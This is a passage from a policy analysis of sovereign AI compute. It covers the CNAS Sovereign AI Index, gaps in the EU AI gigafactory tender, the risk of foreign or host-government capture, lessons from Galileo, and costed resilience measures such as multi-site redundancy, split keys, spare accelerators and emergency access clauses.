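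CNAS's *The Rise of Sovereign AI*, updated in August, covers 184 projects. Of these, 37 per cent disclosed no foreign partner, compared with 31 per cent in April. American companies are involved in four-fifths of the projects with a foreign partner, or about half of all projects. Nvidia alone supplies accelerators to 45 per cent of the infrastructure projects.

The rising share of projects without foreign partners may overstate the move towards independence. CNAS intends "partner" to include any company whose technology a project critically depends on, even without a formal relationship. But the entry for A.X K1, a South Korean model with 519 billion parameters, lists only Korean partners, though it also records that its developers trained it on 1,024 to 1,536 Nvidia H200 accelerators. If the 37 per cent includes projects like this one, some of them rely on American chips as heavily as projects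 with foreign partners do.

The Index also gives the same label to partners with very different powers. A chip designer can refuse new sales, but the chips it has already sold may run for years. A cloud company can close a site it operates within hours. Oracle, for instance, runs Abu Dhabi's "sovereign AI cloud", which has more than 4,000 Nvidia accelerators and comes with a promise that sensitive government data will not leave the emirate.

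CNAS concludes that building a national data centre to escape American cloud companies "only shifts exposure from one layer of the U.S. tech stack to another". This is true of nearly every case in the table, but the shift can still be worthwhile if it gives a government more time to respond.

Fear of a cut-off has also encouraged governments to train models from scratch. CNAS's *Sovereign AI’s Second Wave Is Coming Into View* (2026) reports that such models now make up about 40 per cent of the model projects in the Index. All of them are far behind the frontier, but some are useful. The Swiss canton of Ticino adapted Apertus to translate confidential documents, and the adapted model translates them better than one of Meta's newer Llama models.

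### Foreign control of a locally owned site

The U.S. government now markets American technology as a way for other countries to build sovereign AI. Lawfare's *The Sovereignty Gap in U.S. AI Statecraft* (2026) explains that the partner country decides how to configure its systems and what rules govern them, but the underlying chips, frontier models and cloud services remain American in origin or under American control.

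Washington can use that control even at a site that a foreign government owns, through export licences, software updates or an American operator.

The gigafactory tender is the most detailed attempt to deal with these risks, but its wording leaves gaps. It prohibits a consortium from subcontracting core technical operations to companies established outside the EU, which does not rule out an American cloud company's Irish subsidiary. EuroHPC JU also requires that data on a site's activities be free, in law and in fact, from the security demands and export restrictions of "ineligible third countries", but the United States is an eligible country. Other passages are broader and call for the core infrastructure to be immune from all non-EU laws with effects abroad, so a court might have to decide how much protection the tender gives against American orders.

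The scoring gives bidders little reason to prepare for a chip embargo. Supply-chain security is worth 8 of the 100 technical points, fewer than energy efficiency (10) or performance on speed benchmarks (15). Since the technical points make up 40 per cent of the first-stage score, a bidder that gets the minimum 4 points for its supply chain loses 1.6 per cent of the total. The criterion rewards letters of intent from global suppliers and compliance with export controls, but does not require a stock of spare accelerators. A bidder could do well by showing that it will be a reliable customer of American companies, which would help it get chips on time but not if those companies were ordered to stop deliveries.

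### When the host government is the one captured

Most plans treat the host government as the owner of the reserve and foreign governments as the threat to it. Yew and colleagues trace how sovereignty passed from absolute monarchs to the people in the eighteenth-century revolutions. A cluster that no foreigner can switch off gives a state sovereignty in the older sense, even if its ruler uses it against the population. Yew and colleagues also cite Jiang and Belli's warning that projects presented as digital sovereignty may disguise an ambition for tighter control.

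The Sovereign AI Index does not distinguish between the two meanings either. A project can qualify by serving national security, the economy or the national culture, regardless of who controls the government. The UAE, an authoritarian state, and Japan, a democracy, together account for nearly two-thirds of the investment that CNAS could identify, though some of that investment has only been announced.

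A captured government could take control of a data centre without force by passing an emergency law, replacing the operator's managers and continuing to pay the bills. The gigafactory regulation barely addresses this possibility. EU law governs each site's hosting agreement, but the host country's law applies to anything EU law doesn't cover, and the captured government could rewrite that law.

The public governance body that oversees each gigafactory might do little to restrain a captured host government. If the host is the only state that funds the site, the Commission would be the body's only other member. The Council of the European Union left the body's working arrangements to the hosting agreement. The body can also veto moving critical assets out of the EU, which could delay engineers who wanted to send model weights to safety in Norway or Canada, and the captured government would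 take part in that decision.

### Who decides in an emergency

The gigafactory regulation guarantees priority only to EU-funded research and innovation projects, which get reserved capacity and are scheduled first. That makes sense in an ordinary year, but in an emergency, a hospital or a cyber-defence agency would depend on the special security rules that EuroHPC's board may write.

Those rules would cover only the EU's share of the machine, at most 17 per cent. EuroHPC JU told member states in guidance before the tender that each would manage and allocate its own share. In the first phase of the smallest large gigafactory allowed, the board could therefore direct the equivalent of 6,800 H100s and national governments another 6,800, while commercial customers would have contracts for the remaining 26,400. Armed forces and intelligence agencies would face a further obstacle, because the tender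 does not require sites to be capable of handling classified information.

None of the plans covers a government that has lost control of its country. Suppose a faction seized power in a state that buys computing time on a gigafactory in a neighboring country, and the elected ministers escaped across the border. The contract would name a national authority as the customer, and the faction would control that authority, including its passwords and bank account. Unless the parties had agreed otherwise in advance, the operator would probably keep serving the faction and turn the ministers away.

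### Galileo

Europe has previously built a public system to reduce its dependence on an American one. By the late 1990s its airlines, banks and armed forces relied on GPS, which the US military controls and could degrade or deny. EU governments approved their own satellite navigation system, Galileo, in March 2002.

In December 2001 Paul Wolfowitz, the US deputy defence secretary, warned European defence ministers that Galileo's planned signals could interfere with NATO operations. One of them would have overlapped with a new American military signal, so American forces could not have jammed Galileo on a battlefield without also jamming their own signal. In a June 2004 agreement, the Europeans changed their signal design to avoid this. Europe got an independent system, but the United States kept the ability to block Galileo's civilian signal in a war zone.

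Funding was harder to settle. The EU first expected private investors to pay about two-thirds of the cost of deploying Galileo's satellites, much as it now expects for the gigafactories. Talks collapsed in 2007, and taxpayers took on the cost. Galileo began its first services in December 2016, nearly 15 years after governments approved it and eight years after the original target. Common estimates put its cost by then at around €10 billion, roughly three times the early figure.

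Galileo's designers included some safeguards that most compute plans lack. Its two control centres are in Germany and Italy, and an encrypted service is meant to keep working for authorised government users in a crisis. Galileo has still had trouble with resupply and access. After Russia invaded Ukraine, Europe lost access to the Russian rockets that had launched many of the satellites, and in 2024 it used American ones instead. Britain had helped pay for the system but could no longer help develop the encrypted service after leaving the EU. In July 2019, a fault on the ground interrupted most of Galileo's service for nearly a week, despite the two control centres.

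Galileo shows that allies of the United States can build an alternative to an American system over its objections and keep the alliance. It also suggests that such a system can succeed after its financing has failed, if governments are willing to pay. Most new phones use both GPS and Galileo, so Europeans gained some protection against losing GPS without giving it up. A government could likewise keep buying American models while running a public compute reserve.

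Delay does much more harm in AI than in satellite navigation. A navigation satellite can work for more than a decade, and positions accurate to a few metres remain just as useful throughout, so Galileo was valuable even though it came eight years late. If the leading AI training run grew threefold a year for eight years, it would become more than 6,500 times larger. Galileo also gives a government little new power over its own people, since the satellites only broadcast and receivers need not reveal where they are, whereas a host that seized a training cluster could use it for surveillance or cyberattacks.

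### What better designs would cost

*Sites in several states.* EU rules allow a single gigafactory to have sites in several countries, with at least 75,000 H100-equivalents at the main one. The smaller sites may serve as a backup, and the EU may buy computing time from them. At Colossus 2's expected cost of about $32,000 per H100-equivalent, adding a second site with 25,000 would cost about $800 million, and probably more at European prices. Splitting a fixed total of 100,000 into sites of 75,000 and 25,000 would cost less, but it would cut the largest training run possible at a single site by a quarter.

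The second site would need its own staff, administrator accounts and power supply to operate without the first. It would also need copies of the models. These are cheap to store, since even Kimi K3's 2.8 trillion parameters would take up 5.6 terabytes at 16 bits each, which fits on one large hard drive. Securing them is expensive, because every copy of a secret model gives spies another target.

Several governments could split operating authority, each holding part of the key that unlocks the weights or approves a large training run. Requiring more parts makes the reserve harder to capture but less reliable. Suppose five governments hold one part each, and each has an independent 10 per cent chance of being captured or unreachable. If all five parts are needed, one failure can block the other governments, and the reserve will be available only 59 per cent of the time. If three are enough,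 it will be available 99 per cent of the time, and a captor would need to control three governments. If two are enough, two captured governments could unlock everything, and the chance that at least two are captured or unreachable is about 8 per cent.

The real chances would not be independent. Joint approval also takes time, so members could give standing permission for routine work and require several keys only for large training runs, copying weights and changing the access rules.

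The number of spare accelerators a site should store depends on how fast accelerators fail. If 5 per cent failed each year, a site that started with 40,000 and got no replacements would still have about 32,600 after four years. If 20 per cent failed each year, it would have about 16,400. Keeping all 40,000 running for four years would take 8,000 spares at the lower rate and 32,000 at the higher. At the €32,500 per accelerator that Juijn and colleagues assume, those spares would cost €260 million and just over €1 billion respectively.

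The spares would also be four years out of date by the end. It would be cheaper to keep old machines after each upgrade instead of selling them, and to spend the stockpile budget on parts whose failure can stop a whole hall, such as network switches, cooling pumps and power equipment. The site would also need software that runs without permission from a foreign server. The gigafactory regulation lets EuroHPC negotiate joint contracts for advanced processors, and it could use these to order spares for all the sites. The spares should be in each country before a crisis, because moving American chips across a border might require an American licence.

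*Pre-agreed emergency access.* Every commercial contract could give governments the right to take over the whole machine for a limited time. At full size, a large gigafactory would have about 66,000 H100-equivalents outside the public share. Taking these for 30 days and compensating customers at an assumed €2 an hour for each would cost about €95 million. Customers would probably also want a discount for accepting the risk. Woodward and Rogoyski note that allied users who lost Anthropic's models in June had no contractual remedy, so a clause giving public users a firm claim would be an improvement.

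The agreement would have to name who can declare an emergency, which users get priority, who can challenge the decision and when the emergency powers end. If ministers alone could declare one, the clause would make a takeover easier. Requiring the consent of a second government or an independent court would reduce that risk but delay the declaration by some hours or days.

A compute reserve would also have to settle who speaks for a member state when two governments claim to. This question arose over Venezuela's gold at the Bank of England. Nicolás Maduro and Juan Guaidó each claimed to be president and appointed rival central-bank boards, and in 2021 the UK Supreme Court ruled that British courts had to accept the British government's recognition of Guaidó. Without its own rule, a reserve might leave the same choice to the government that hosts the machines. Members could instead agree to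 vote on the question without the disputed state, or each could name in advance a parliament or court entitled to act for it if its government fell. They would still risk backing the wrong side, and the faction that had seized power might retaliate against the host.
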